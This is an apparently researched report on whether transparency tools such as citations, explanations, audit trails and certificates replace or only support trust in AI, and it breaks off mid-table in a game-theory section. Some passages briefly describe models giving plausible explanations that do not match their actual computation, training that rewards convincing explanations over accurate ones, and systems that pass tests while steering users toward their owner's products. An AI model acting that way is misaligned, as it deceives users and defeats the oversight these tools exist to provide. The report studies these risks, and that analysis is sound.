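# Can transparency tools replace human trust in AI systems, or only support it?

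## What trust, reliance and checking mean, and what is being asked

Transparency tools let people see or test what an artificial intelligence (AI) system did, or why it did it. Examples include links from a chatbot's claims to web pages, a hospital's log of every recommendation from its diagnostic software, and a mathematical proof that a controller never lets a train exceed the speed limit. Developers and regulators promote these tools because AI systems make mistakes that can look just like correct answers, and because few users can inspect the systems for themselves.

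People disagree about how transparency tools affect trust. Some think the tools give trust a sound basis but do not remove the need for it. Others think that good enough checking makes trust unnecessary, just as a customer who counts the change does not need to trust the cashier. Checking here means any deliberate effort to find out whether an output or action is right. A more pessimistic view is that checking undermines trust, because people who check, or who know that someone is checking them, come to trust less or behave worse. Part of the disagreement is verbal, since writers use "trust" for an attitude, a behaviour and a quality of the thing trusted.

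### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The most widely used definition of trust comes from workplace research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person trusting, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Trust in this sense requires having something to lose. Mayer and colleagues also distinguished being willing to take a risk from taking it. In their model, a person compares their trust in the other party with the perceived risk of the situation, and takes the risk only if the trust is greater.

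The closing clause of that definition allows for monitoring. A manager who could read every file an employee produces can still trust the employee, provided the manager would be willing to depend on the employee with or without that access.

Lee and See applied the idea to machines in *Trust in automation* (2004). They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable, where an agent can be a person or an automated system. They treated reliance as a behaviour that trust influences but does not determine. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on. This report keeps that distinction, using "trust" to mean a willingness to depend on someone or something that could let you down, expecting that it will not, and "reliance" to mean acting on a system's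 output, whether or not you trust the system.

Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in a person or system that make trust in them well placed. For people, Mayer and colleagues named ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles which that person accepts). For automation, Lee and See named the counterparts as performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Transparency tools do not address these three equally. A record of past accuracy is evidence about performance and an explanation may be evidence about process, but purpose depends on the intentions of people outside the system.

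Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each occur without the other two. Suppose a driver believes that the local mechanic is honest and skilled. The mechanic is a cheat, but the car never breaks down, so the driver trusts the mechanic without ever relying on the garage. Now suppose the driver rightly distrusts the mechanic, but the car fails on a Sunday when no other garage is open. The driver then relies on a mechanic who is neither trusted nor trustworthy. Finally, suppose the mechanic is excellent, but a false rumour keeps the driver away. The mechanic is then trustworthy, but the driver neither trusts nor relies on the garage.

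Real cases show the same gaps. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) cites Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without a medical qualification. Her patients very probably trusted her because they didn't know she was unqualified. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet shifted their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. A survey alone would have suggested that they were more cautious about AI advice than their behaviour showed.

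### What each tool reveals, and to whom

The tools differ in what they reveal and how much skill they require. They also differ in whom the user has to believe after using them, though this gets less attention.

| Tool | What it reveals | Who can use it | Whom the user must still believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited sources | Where a claim comes from, and whether the source supports it | Anyone able to find and understand the source | The source's author and publisher |
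| Explanations | Reasons, steps or input features behind an output | People who know enough of the subject to judge them | The developer, that the explanation matches what the system computed |
| Confidence displays | An estimate of how likely an output is to be right | Anyone deciding which outputs to check | Whoever tested the estimates against real outcomes |
| Audit trails | A record of the system's actions for later examination | Auditors, regulators and investigators with access | Whoever keeps the records, and whoever inspects them |
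| Certificates | That some body judged the system to meet a standard | Anyone can read one; few can repeat the assessment | The certifier, and the authors of the standard |
| Formal verification | A proof that the system has a stated property for every possible input | Specialists, with software that checks the proof | Whoever stated the property, and the makers of the proof-checking software |

The entry for explanations follows a distinction in *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023). An explanation represents how a system works, so the user has to trust the developer that it is accurate. Transparency in the strict sense exposes the actual operation, which, according to the paper, reduces the need to trust the developer. This argument is sound for a reader who can follow the operation. But a patient who receives the full code of a diagnostic model is hardly better off, because the patient needs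 an expert to read it and must then trust that expert.

Audit trails are designed to divide the work in this way. *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (2019) describes auditability technologies as methods that let third parties challenge a model's operation and outcomes. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) applies the term auditability to the design features and organisational processes that make an audit possible, and the audits themselves may examine fairness, security and accountability as well as performance. Most users will never open an audit trail, so any benefit they get from it depends on someone else inspecting it.

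### Calibration: the example of 80 answers in 100

Calibration is how closely people's trust in a system, or reliance on it, matches what the system deserves. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty automated navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers, which put the benefits of the automation at risk.

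Researchers have no settled way to measure the match. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers had not agreed on a definition of appropriate trust and often confused it with appropriate reliance. A small calculation shows why the choice of measure matters.

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One user, the guesser, accepts 80 of the answers at random. Another, the checker, looks into the answers before accepting 80 of them.

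| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Checker | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Both users accept 80% of the answers from a system that is right 80% of the time, so both look perfectly calibrated by that total alone. But the checker accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, while the guesser accepts 80% of each. The guesser's trust has no resolution, which is Lee and See's term for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

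Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned this distinction into a formula. Their reliance level is the probability that a person follows the AI when the person's own answer differs from it. They leave out cases of agreement, because following advice that matches one's own view shows nothing about reliance. They then split the gap between a person's score and the best attainable score into two losses. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions. With R for the best attainable score, Rm for the best score possible at the person's own reliance level, and B for the score the person achieved, the split is:

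R − B = (R − Rm) + (Rm − B)

In the example, suppose the 100 items are yes-or-no questions on which each user at first disagreed with the AI, so that rejecting a wrong answer leaves the user with the right one. Suppose also that an ideal user could spot every error. Then R is 100. Rm is also 100, because someone who accepts exactly 80 answers could accept the 80 right ones. The guesser makes 68 correct decisions (64 + 4) and the checker makes 92 (76 + 16). Reliance loss is zero for both, so the whole shortfall, 32 points for the guesser and 8 for the checker, is discrimination loss.

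Guo and colleagues also compare people with a baseline, the score from always following whichever of the human or the AI is better overall. Here that means accepting everything, which scores 80. The guesser, who scores 68, would have done better by accepting everything. The checker gains 12 of the 20 points between the baseline and the ideal. A transparency tool that moved users from accepting everything to accepting 80% at random would therefore make them look more discerning but lower their score.

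Many experiments cannot detect such a result. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that used at least one objective measure of appropriate reliance. Ten scored acceptance and rejection across all decisions. Another ten focused on disagreements, measuring how often people switched to correct advice after an initial error and how often they kept a correct judgement despite wrong advice. The reviewers concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether reliance is appropriate. Users who report that they "trust the system more" after seeing an explanation may therefore be making better or worse decisions.

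Even good counts measure only outcomes, and *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that such measures cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance. A user who accepts a correct answer without reading it scores the same as one who verifies it. The example also assumes that every answer is either right or wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the output of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, may be partly correct or a matter of opinion.

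### Three claims and what would count for each

Checking substitutes for trust if trust matters less when people check more. To test this, a researcher has to compare trusting and wary users, with and without a tool, on an outcome such as the number of good decisions they make. Suppose that without the tool, trusting users make 70 good decisions in 100 and wary users make 50, a difference of 20. If the figures with the tool are 90 and 88, the difference has fallen to 2, and the tool has largely replaced trust.

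Checking complements trust if each makes the other more useful, and this is the precise version of the claim that tools support trust. In the same invented experiment, figures of 95 and 60 with the tool would support this claim, because trust would then make a difference of 35 decisions. This might happen if wary users ignored the tool as well as the system. A rise in trust after the tool was introduced would not be enough, because it would show that the tool produces trust but leave open whether trust and checking do more together than apart.

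Crowding out occurs when checking or controlling weakens trust or trustworthy behaviour. Mayer and colleagues describe how each can happen. Under a strong control system, people may attribute a colleague's good conduct to the controls and never learn that the colleague is trustworthy. An employee under frequent surveillance may take it as a sign of distrust and retaliate when the chance comes. Evidence for crowding out would be lower trust or worse conduct among people in a checked condition than among similar people in an unchecked one, with both groups having the same information about performance. The information must be the same because checking can also lower trust by revealing poor performance. A user who follows a chatbot's citation, finds that the source does not exist and trusts the chatbot less has become better calibrated, so this loss of trust is not crowding out.

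Lumineau, Long and colleagues (2023), writing about organisations, note that control combined with trust can accompany high commitment and performance, while some forms of control may undermine trust. Both can be true of a transparency tool, which might make trust more productive among people who still trust the system while reducing how many do.

The way a study measures trust can make its findings about checking misleading. Mayer and colleagues proposed scoring monitoring in reverse, as a sign that a person is not taking a risk on the other party, and some formal models go further and define trust as checking less. If a study measures trust by how seldom people check, more checking means less trust by definition, so we can't tell from the result whether checking has replaced trust as an attitude.

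### Trust in the model, the developer and the record-keeper

"Trust in AI" can mean trust in several things. In *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues list the provider, the developers, the particular tool, its training data and the individual output. Trust in the model, its developer, and whoever keeps or inspects the records matters most for questions about transparency.

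In software that reads X-rays, for example, the model, its developer and the hospital's log can fail independently. The model may miss a fracture even though its developer tested it honestly. The developer may have hidden poor test results for one group of patients, even if the model reads today's image correctly. The log may be incomplete, so that an investigator later finds no trace of a warning the software gave. A cited source or a second reading of the image helps with a missed fracture but does little about hidden test results or an incomplete log.

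Checking can therefore move trust from one thing to another without reducing the total. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) describes how researchers proposed audits to create trust in AI, and then had to ask how people could come to trust the audits. Certificates raise the same problem. Everett and colleagues warn that developers could misuse badges for "trustworthy" AI to win trust that their systems do not deserve. A buyer who stops examining a model because it has a badge now depends on the certifier, and often knows less about the certifier than about the model.

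## Philosophical arguments about whether checking leaves room for trust

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can trust something and check it at the same time. If checking rules out trust, a transparency tool displaces trust whenever someone uses it. If the two are compatible, the tool might give trust better grounds or damage it. Some philosophers also doubt that people should want to trust machines at all. Several of these arguments depend heavily on how trust is defined.

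### Trust as the absence of checking

The social theorist Jon Elster treats trust as the result of two decisions: to engage with another party, and then to abstain from monitoring them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a state of mind in which a person stops questioning whether something can do its job. A climber who trusts a rope puts worries about it out of mind, and someone who trusts an online calendar simply goes to the meeting that it lists. Both definitions are narrower than a willingness to depend on something, and they lead to a short argument:

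1. To trust a system is to stop questioning whether it will do its job.
2. To check the system's output is to question whether it has done its job.
3. Therefore nobody can trust a system and check its output at the same time.

On this view, a reader who follows a chatbot's link to see whether the source supports the claim is not trusting the chatbot.

The second premise is weaker, because people often check for reasons other than doubt. A pilot may have complete confidence in the ground crew and still inspect the aircraft before take-off because the rules require it. Elster's definition implies that this pilot does not trust the crew, which is odd because the pilot would fly without the inspection if the rules allowed it. The definition from Mayer and colleagues fits this case better, since the pilot would depend on the crew even without being able to monitor them.

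Someone who accepts both premises can still hold that checking supports trust, provided the checking comes first. The climber inspects the rope at home and so does not think about it on the rock face. Philosophers dispute whether the same is possible with AI. Baron claims that people can appropriately trust a system that nobody can explain if they have a sound inductive basis, such as a good record of past performance. Fan replies that the opacity of these systems disqualifies them from such trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

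The support that past checking gives to trust depends partly on how many answers were checked. Suppose a user checks 100 randomly chosen answers and finds no errors. A system that is wrong 3% of the time would pass this test about once in 20 tries, since 0.97^100 is about 0.05. The user can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 3%, but not that it is zero.

Past checking can justify present trust only if the system and the task also stay the same, so people need to check again when either changes. Climbers know roughly how ropes wear out, but a chatbot's users may not know that the developer has replaced the model, or that their new question about inheritance law is very different from the cooking questions it answered well.

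An unquestioning attitude is also a poor fit for a system that is good but not excellent. In the earlier example of a system that gets 80 answers in 100 right, a user who has stopped questioning also accepts the 20 wrong ones, which is over-reliance even if the user feels at ease. A more sensible user might stop questioning something narrower, such as the chatbot's spelling, and keep checking its citations.

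Loi, Ferrario and Viganò's formal measure similarly links trust to not monitoring, so the earlier caution about counting checks as distrust applies to it too.

### Transparency as surveillance

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill rejected the common belief that transparency and trust go together. She said that people who know the public will read everything they write "may massage the truth". Head teachers write bland reports and employers write uninformative references. Readers who know this have less reason to believe what they read.

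Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), calls this the deception argument and thinks that the damage can go further. Transparency can change what experts do as well as what they say. Nguyen calls the resulting argument "epistemic intrusion":

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts cannot grasp many of the experts' actual reasons.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to justify themselves in terms that non-experts can grasp.
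4. This pressure distorts what experts do and say.

The argument rests mainly on the second premise. Some reasons, such as a statistician's grounds for thinking an analysis unsound, take training to assess even when an expert writes them out in full. Others are hard to write down. A skilled paediatrician can look at a baby's skin tone, movement and eye contact and tell at a glance that the baby is ill, but could not turn that judgement into a rule for a parent or a health minister to apply.

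The distortion comes in degrees, and each has a possible counterpart in AI.

| Effect on the expert | Example from Nguyen | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deception: inventing reasons for the record | A doctor acts on trained instinct, then writes down a reason that fits the official criteria | A model gives a plausible explanation that does not match how it computed the answer |
| Limitation: doing only what outsiders will accept | An arts agency considers only plays with decent box-office prospects, then chooses among them on merit | A hospital gives up its most accurate model because nobody can explain it |
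| Guidance: adopting the public measure as a goal | Law schools come to treat their place in a magazine's rankings as their main aim | A developer trains a model to score well on a public test, at the expense of other uses |

Nguyen cites the American watchdog Charity Navigator, which for years rated charities mainly on how little they spent on overhead. Charities competed for better ratings by cutting staff so far that their work suffered. Nguyen also cites the US State Department, which judged other countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A government that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty looked like a failure because it had fewer traffickers to convict.

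A second argument concerns what Nguyen calls intimate reasons, whose force only members of a community can fully appreciate because it depends on their shared experiences. If the community has to justify itself to outsiders, its members must disguise these reasons or stop acting on them. Nguyen saw this happen at a university whose support programme for LGBTQ+ students wanted to set up safe spaces. The administrators understood the case for the spaces in outline but did not appreciate its force, and they worried more that the spaces would be discriminatory.

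The second premise certainly applies to machines, since few users can follow a neural network's computations, and its makers often can't either. The pressure in the third premise works differently. An auditor who reads a log next month cannot change the model's output today unless the model's input reveals that an audit is coming. But pressure can act through training. If developers reward explanations that human raters find convincing, they may get convincing explanations instead of accurate ones, which resembles deception even if nobody intended it. The argument about intimate reasons hardly applies to a model, because it depends on a community's shared experience.

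Both arguments apply to the people who build the model. Engineers and safety testers use trained judgement that they cannot fully put into words, and each team develops its own understanding of which warning signs matter. If these people expected every internal message about a model's flaws to become public, they would have a reason to write fewer.

However, Nguyen gives a reason to demand more transparency from AI developers than from arts funders. The example is COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to predict whether an offender will commit another crime. Its developers had to decide whether the program should take account of people's social and economic circumstances. Doing so improves its predictions but can lead to harsher treatment of the poor. Experts in machine learning are not experts in fairness, so outside scrutiny of that choice does not override a better judgement. But they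 do know how to write a given idea of fairness into software, and outside scrutiny of that work could still override their better judgement.

A defender of transparency can reply that these harms depend on who is watching and how often. Fellow experts misunderstand less than the general public, and occasional inspection leaves more freedom than constant monitoring. Nguyen largely agrees, and suggests that experts need a leash, "but a long and loose one". Measuring results also does little harm where there is a litmus test, meaning a success that non-experts can recognise, such as a bridge that stays up. A controller that keeps a train below the speed limit passes such a test, but there is no equivalent test for advice about how to care for a dying parent.

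Outsiders can also treat a poor measure as decisive, as donors did when they judged charities by their running costs. A reader who sees that every claim in a chatbot's answer has a working link may not notice what the answer left out.

Nguyen's evidence comes from histories of institutions, most of them subject to crude numerical measures. These histories show that the distortion happens, but not how common it is or how much it reduces trust. Laboratory experiments on crowding out test the effect on trust more directly.

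### Records as evidence, and the regress of checkers

Both philosophers see a role for checking. Nguyen describes it as a safeguard while people develop better relationships of trust, "and not a replacement for trust". O'Neill objected to excessive information and crude targets, but argued in the same lectures that well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry. She called for "intelligent accountability", in which people with enough time and experience assess the evidence and report on it.

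This leads to the view that transparency tools improve trust without removing the need for it. People place trust well only if they have evidence that the other party is trustworthy, and sources, logs and tests supply some of that evidence. But a log may be incomplete, and its value depends on the people who keep it and read it.

Warren von Eschenbach's *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (2021) defends a version of this view for AI. It argues that people should ask whether they can trust the whole socio-technical system, meaning the people, organisations and devices that work together towards a goal. In a cancer clinic, for example, the patient trusts the doctor, the doctor trusts the technician, and the technician can interpret the software's explanations. Companies and hospitals have to earn this trust, and von Eschenbach recommends ethics-based audits as one way to do so.

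The weakness is that the links may all depend on the same evidence. If the doctor, the technician and the hospital all rely on one test report from the software's vendor, the patient has only one piece of evidence, even though three parties vouch for the software. Von Eschenbach also accepts that someone who adopts a model on experts' advice trusts the experts rather than the model, and may remain sceptical about the model.

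This raises the problem of who checks the checkers:

1. Anyone who relies on a check needs some assurance that the check is sound.
2. That assurance comes either from a further check or from trust.
3. A further check needs assurance too, and nobody can go on checking for ever.
4. Therefore every chain of checks ends in trust.

Nguyen gives the example of a public that appoints expert regulators to watch the pharmaceutical industry. The regulators may come to serve the industry instead, often because they hope to work for it later. The public then faces the same choice between trust and transparency "up a level". It must either trust the regulators or make them justify themselves in public, which limits their use of expertise in the same way as before.

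Science works in a similar way. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, recalls John Hardwig's argument that no individual researcher has the full justification for results that a group produced. Hardwig concluded that much of our knowledge ultimately depends on the trustworthiness of the group's members. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, looks for a more basic trust in people, objects and our own senses that comes before we can form any justified beliefs.

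The regress shows that checking can never remove all trust, but checking can replace trust in the thing being checked. A customer who counts the change still relies on eyesight and on the banknotes being genuine, but not on the cashier. Similarly, a reader who opens a court judgment and finds the passage a chatbot quoted is trusting the court's website and no longer has to trust the chatbot about the quotation.

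Even when a system is audited, users can still depend heavily on the auditor's honesty. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 100 answers, and an auditor catches 90% of them, leaving 2. If the auditor is a fraud who catches nothing, all 20 errors get through. With a second auditor who is equally good and works independently, only 0.2 errors per 100 answers get through, and if one of the two is a fraud, the number rises only to 2. Users therefore depend less on each auditor's honesty. But if the second auditor only reads the first one's report, 2 errors still get through, and users depend entirely on the first auditor. Adding checkers helps only if they do not depend on each other.

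The philosopher Philip Kitcher suggested another way to limit the damage, which he called indirect calibration. Anyone can see that bridges stay up, which gives them reason to trust the engineers who build them. The engineers can judge the materials scientists whose work they use, those scientists can judge applied physicists and statisticians, and these can judge theoretical physicists. Nguyen thinks this is the best that people with limited minds can manage, although it still leaves them depending on experts whose work they will never understand.

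AI auditing can copy this method when results eventually become visible, such as whether a patient develops the predicted disease. The method is less helpful when nobody follows up on the predictions or when the auditors depend on the developer for income.

### Whether trust needs an open box

Von Eschenbach first argues that trust in the AI itself requires transparency. Relying on someone requires only thinking them competent, while trusting them also requires reason to believe that they will act in one's interests. Suppose a client who cares about climate change hires a broker, who earns a good return by knowingly investing the client's money in coal. The client can reasonably feel betrayed, because how and why the broker acted mattered as well as the result. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with very many parameters, hides how and why a system acts as it does, so von Eschenbach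 concludes that trust in such a system is not fitting, however accurate it is.

One example is Deep Patient, a network that researchers trained on 12 years of medical records from 700,000 patients. It predicted diseases such as diabetes and schizophrenia better than simpler algorithms, but the researchers could not explain how. Von Eschenbach thinks patients need only enough insight into a particular decision to see that it is competent and serves their interests, not an understanding of every step.

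Thomas Mitchell argued in 2025 that being unable to follow an AI system's workings should not entirely prevent people from trusting it, though there may be other reasons not to. An obvious argument for this view is that people are opaque too, since nobody inspects a friend's brain before trusting them. Von Eschenbach answers that we want to know a person's reasons and motives, not the physical mechanism behind them.

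That answer is right about people, but it supports the demand for transparency less than it seems to. We learn about people's motives largely from their conduct. The broker's client finds out about the coal from a list of investments, without access to the broker's mind. Records of an AI system's outputs can be revealing in the same way. Journalists at ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with what defendants later did, and reported that the program wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk much more often than white ones. Other analysts have disputed their conclusion about racial bias, but both sides could argue from the results without agreeing on how the program worked.

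The proposal to trust the wider system also weakens the original requirement. If patients can trust the software through their doctors, they do not need transparency themselves, as long as someone in the chain has it. Yet von Eschenbach accepts that deep learning may be opaque even to experts. In that case, either nobody can properly trust it or thorough testing can partly replace understanding. Relying on testing is the more plausible option for a well-defined task such as predicting diabetes, which favours Mitchell's position. It is less convincing where the user has to judge whose interests a system serves, because a system can be accurate in tests and still steer people towards its owner's products.

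Some ethicists accept that users need reasons but think that transparency supplies the wrong ones. They call for justifiability, meaning that a system should help people understand why its decision is correct, even if it reached that decision another way. In one of their cases, a doctor favours chemotherapy for a man with advanced cancer, while the software recommends palliative care. A faithful explanation might reveal that the software took the man's ethnicity into account, which would alarm everyone without resolving the disagreement. A justification would be that chemotherapy could cause mouth ulcers and loss of appetite, and that this man sees little point in living if he can't enjoy food with his community. The doctor had overlooked this and can now take it into account.

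A fluent system could justify almost any decision, even a discriminatory one. Suppose a bank's software refuses a black applicant with a credit score of 680 because the score is below 720, but refuses similar white applicants only when their scores are below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so no single refusal letter reveals the problem. Defenders of justifiability reply that auditors should compare the reasons given across many decisions. This is a good reply, but it brings back the need for an audit trail.

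The same ethicists argue that a system can justify a wrong decision only by getting some fact or inference wrong, so competent users will catch more errors. This is true only if users notice the mistake. A persuasive defence of a wrong answer could just as easily increase over-reliance, and only experiments can show which happens more often.

### Trust as the wrong goal

Another criticism, from Benk and Sokol's *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), is that researchers apply calibration itself to decisions it does not fit. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail, with fog on both paths and a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but we can infer little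 from that about whether taking the path was a good decision.

Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, in which people know the options and their possible consequences, from large-world problems, in which some of these are unknown or unknowable. Calibrating trust requires a correct answer to compare with the AI's, a standard that stays the same, and a settled list of options. In large-world problems all of these can be missing, and talking to the AI may even change what the user wants. Trusting the AI is also only one way to handle uncertainty. A hiker in fog, for example, could wait for it to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced. Benk and Sokol want AI systems to help people work out their goals, their options and how to decide, as well as which option to choose.

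This warning fairly applies to the example of 80 right answers in 100 and to Guo and colleagues' formula, which requires a known best score. Both can be used to score answers to questions such as whether a cited case exists, but not advice on whether to change careers.

The paper's title overstates its argument, though. Benk and Sokol say that trust is not irrelevant and that calibration is useful for small-world problems. Large decisions also contain small ones. Someone considering a career change still needs to know whether the salary figures are right, and a cited source can help with that. A person who asks an AI to help list the options also has to trust it not to leave out an important one, and that trust is much harder to check.

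### Reliance without trust

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of "trust in AI". *Caveat Usor* (2023) contrasts them with "trust enthusiasts", who believe that once developers have built trustworthy AI, people can and should trust it. Karen Jones made a classic statement of the objection in 1996, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. She argued that trust involves counting on another's goodwill, which only things with wills can have. Because machinery has no will, people can rely on it but cannot trust it. Katherine Hawley's account of betrayal supports the same distinction. It is appropriate to feel betrayed when someone we trusted fails us, but a driver whose car won't start has grounds only for annoyance.

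There are two good replies. First, Nguyen's climber seems to trust the rope rather than merely use it, and needs no theory about the rope's intentions to do so. Second, Jones's definition allows trust in agents "natural or artificial", though it does not settle the dispute over whether an AI system that plans and acts over many steps counts as an agent with a will. Under the broader definition of trust as a willingness to depend, machines easily qualify as things people can trust.

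If the objection is right, users have no trust in the model for checking to replace, support or crowd out. The only question about the model would be whether transparency tools help people rely on it when it is right and not when it is wrong. Questions about trust would concern the people around the model, such as developers, auditors and record-keepers. Evidence about how employees respond to surveillance would apply to these people but not to the model, which has no goodwill to lose. A hospital could ask how often its X-ray software misses fractures instead of whether staff trust the software, but it would still have to decide whether to trust the company that supplied the figure.

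## Formal models in which trust means checking less often

Some researchers avoid the dispute about goodwill by defining trust in terms of observable behaviour. They say people trust a system to the extent that they rely on it without putting much effort into checking it. This resembles Elster's definition, except that trust comes in degrees. The definition applies to both people and machines, and researchers can use it to calculate when trust is worthwhile.

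### Turning trust into a quantity

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, distinguished two meanings of trust. Simple trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something without controlling it, and reflective trust is a belief that it is trustworthy. Trust typically combines the two, but a commuter who follows a navigation app out of habit may have only simple trust.

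The same researchers later built a measure around the idea of relying without control. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, treat trust as a property that reliance has to a greater or lesser degree, provided the person expects to gain from it overall. Two rules govern the degree:

1. If a person's view of the other party's reliability stays the same, planning more monitoring means trusting less.
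2. If planned monitoring stays the same, expecting to gain more means trusting more.

In one model, the stakes are the expected gain, S = pG − (1 − p)L, where G is the gain from success, L is the loss from failure, and p is the person's own estimate of the chance of success. The amount the person plans at the outset to spend on monitoring is m. As m rises, so does p, because people who plan to supervise expect better results.

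In one example, a chief executive named Claire has a team starting a project that would bring in $150,000 if it succeeded and lose $100,000 if it failed. Claire puts the chance of success at 60% with no supervision and 86% with $65,000 of supervision. With supervision, the project's expected return is 0.86 × 150,000 − 0.14 × 100,000 = $115,000, before subtracting the cost of supervision.

Loi and colleagues score trust, t, as 1 when there is no monitoring. Each extra dollar of monitoring then reduces it, by more when trust is high and by less when the stakes are high. The version they use for Claire is:

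dt/dm = −t² / S(m), which gives t = 1 / (1 + ∫ dm/S(m))

The integral runs from zero to the planned level of monitoring. Claire's confidence rises in a straight line, so S(m) is 50,000 + m and the integral is ln(115,000/50,000), or about 0.83. Her trust is therefore 1/1.83, or 55% of full trust, even though she is 86% confident of success.

This figure is less precise than it looks because it depends on an exponent of 2, which is one choice among many. As the exponent approaches 1, Claire's score falls to 43%. Loi and colleagues suggest estimating the exponent by asking Claire how much she trusts the team at very low levels of monitoring, so the method requires some trust ratings as input before it can produce any.

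Scoring zero monitoring as full trust also means that someone with poor expectations can count as trusting fully. Suppose Claire thought the chance of success was only 41% and planned no supervision because nobody was free to do it. The stakes would still be slightly positive, at $2,500, so the formula would score her as trusting fully, although Loi and colleagues intend such poor expectations to count as low trust.

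The measure is least helpful when the cost of checking changes. If new software cut the cost of Claire's supervision to $6,500, the formula would put her trust at 92%, although she would be watching the team just as closely. Loi and colleagues rule out this comparison because they think scores are comparable only within one context, and cheaper monitoring technology changes the context. That restriction is sensible, but it means the measure cannot show whether a new transparency tool has raised or lowered trust.

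### Trust as efficient reliance

Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, starts from three things people want when they rely on AI: to accept its outputs when they are right and reject them when they are wrong, to do so without wasting effort, and to have good reasons based on what the system can do. Ferrario then defines trust as the efficiency of appropriate reliance.

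Bob, an imaginary lung specialist, uses AI to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. He and his colleagues all accept its correct predictions and reject its mistakes. But Bob also studies the system's documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions, and has an engineer build him an interface for inspecting the model. He trusts the system less than his colleagues do, because he uses more time and resources to get the same result.

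Bob's trust can rise if he checks less or if he becomes more confident in the system. The second possibility matters in hospitals that require checks, because Bob can grow to trust the system more while still doing all of them.

Ferrario also considers how trust changes over time. An explanation tool may lower Bob's trust at first, because exploring the explanations takes effort. If he learns from them that the system is accurate, he can check less in later cases, and his trust rises. More checking means less trust within a single decision, but it can support trust later, as it does for the climber who inspects a rope at home.

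It is hard to tell whether someone who checks less often is being efficient or careless. In the earlier example of 80 right answers in 100, the checker made 12 more correct decisions than someone who accepts everything. Whether those 12 are worth the effort depends on how much harm the errors would do. Bob usually can't know at the time which predictions are wrong, so he can't tell from his own light checking whether it is efficient. Ferrario acknowledges that researchers have not yet tested the quantitative account systematically.

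### A repeated game between users and developers

Developers may also change what they build in response to how much users check. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) study this with evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread because people copy them.

In their game, one user meets one developer for a fixed number of rounds. The developer builds either a safe or an unsafe system and does not change it during the game. The user follows one of five strategies:

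- **Always adopt:** use the system in every round and never check it.
- **Never adopt:** stay away from the system.
- **Always check:** use the system in the first round, check in every round, and carry on using it only if it proves safe.
- **Check, then trust:** begin in the same way, but after a set number of safe rounds in a row, keep using the system and check only occasionally.
- **Check, then distrust:** begin in the same way, but after a set number of unsafe rounds in a row, stay away and check only occasionally.

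A safe system gives the user a benefit b in each round. An unsafe one gives μb, where μ is a risk factor that is negative if the system does net harm. Each check costs ε. With r rounds, θ initial checks and a probability q of checking in each later round, the user who checks and then trusts earns on average per round:

- b − [θ + (r − θ)q]ε / r from a safe developer
- μb/r − ε from an unsafe developer

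The first term of the second formula is small because this user adopts the unsafe system only once.

Suppose the benefit is 10, there are 20 rounds and the risk factor is −1, meaning an unsafe system does as much harm as a safe one does good. The user checks three times and then has a 10% chance of checking in each of the other 17 rounds, for an average of 4.7 checks. If a check costs 1, the user earns 10 − 4.7/20 = 9.765 from a safe developer and −10/20 − 1 = −1.5 from an unsafe one. The table gives the results for all five strategies, with the same numbers of checks for the user who learns to distrust.

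| User's strategy | Safe developer, check costs 1 | Unsafe developer, check costs 1 | Safe developer, check costs 5 | Unsafe developer, check costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
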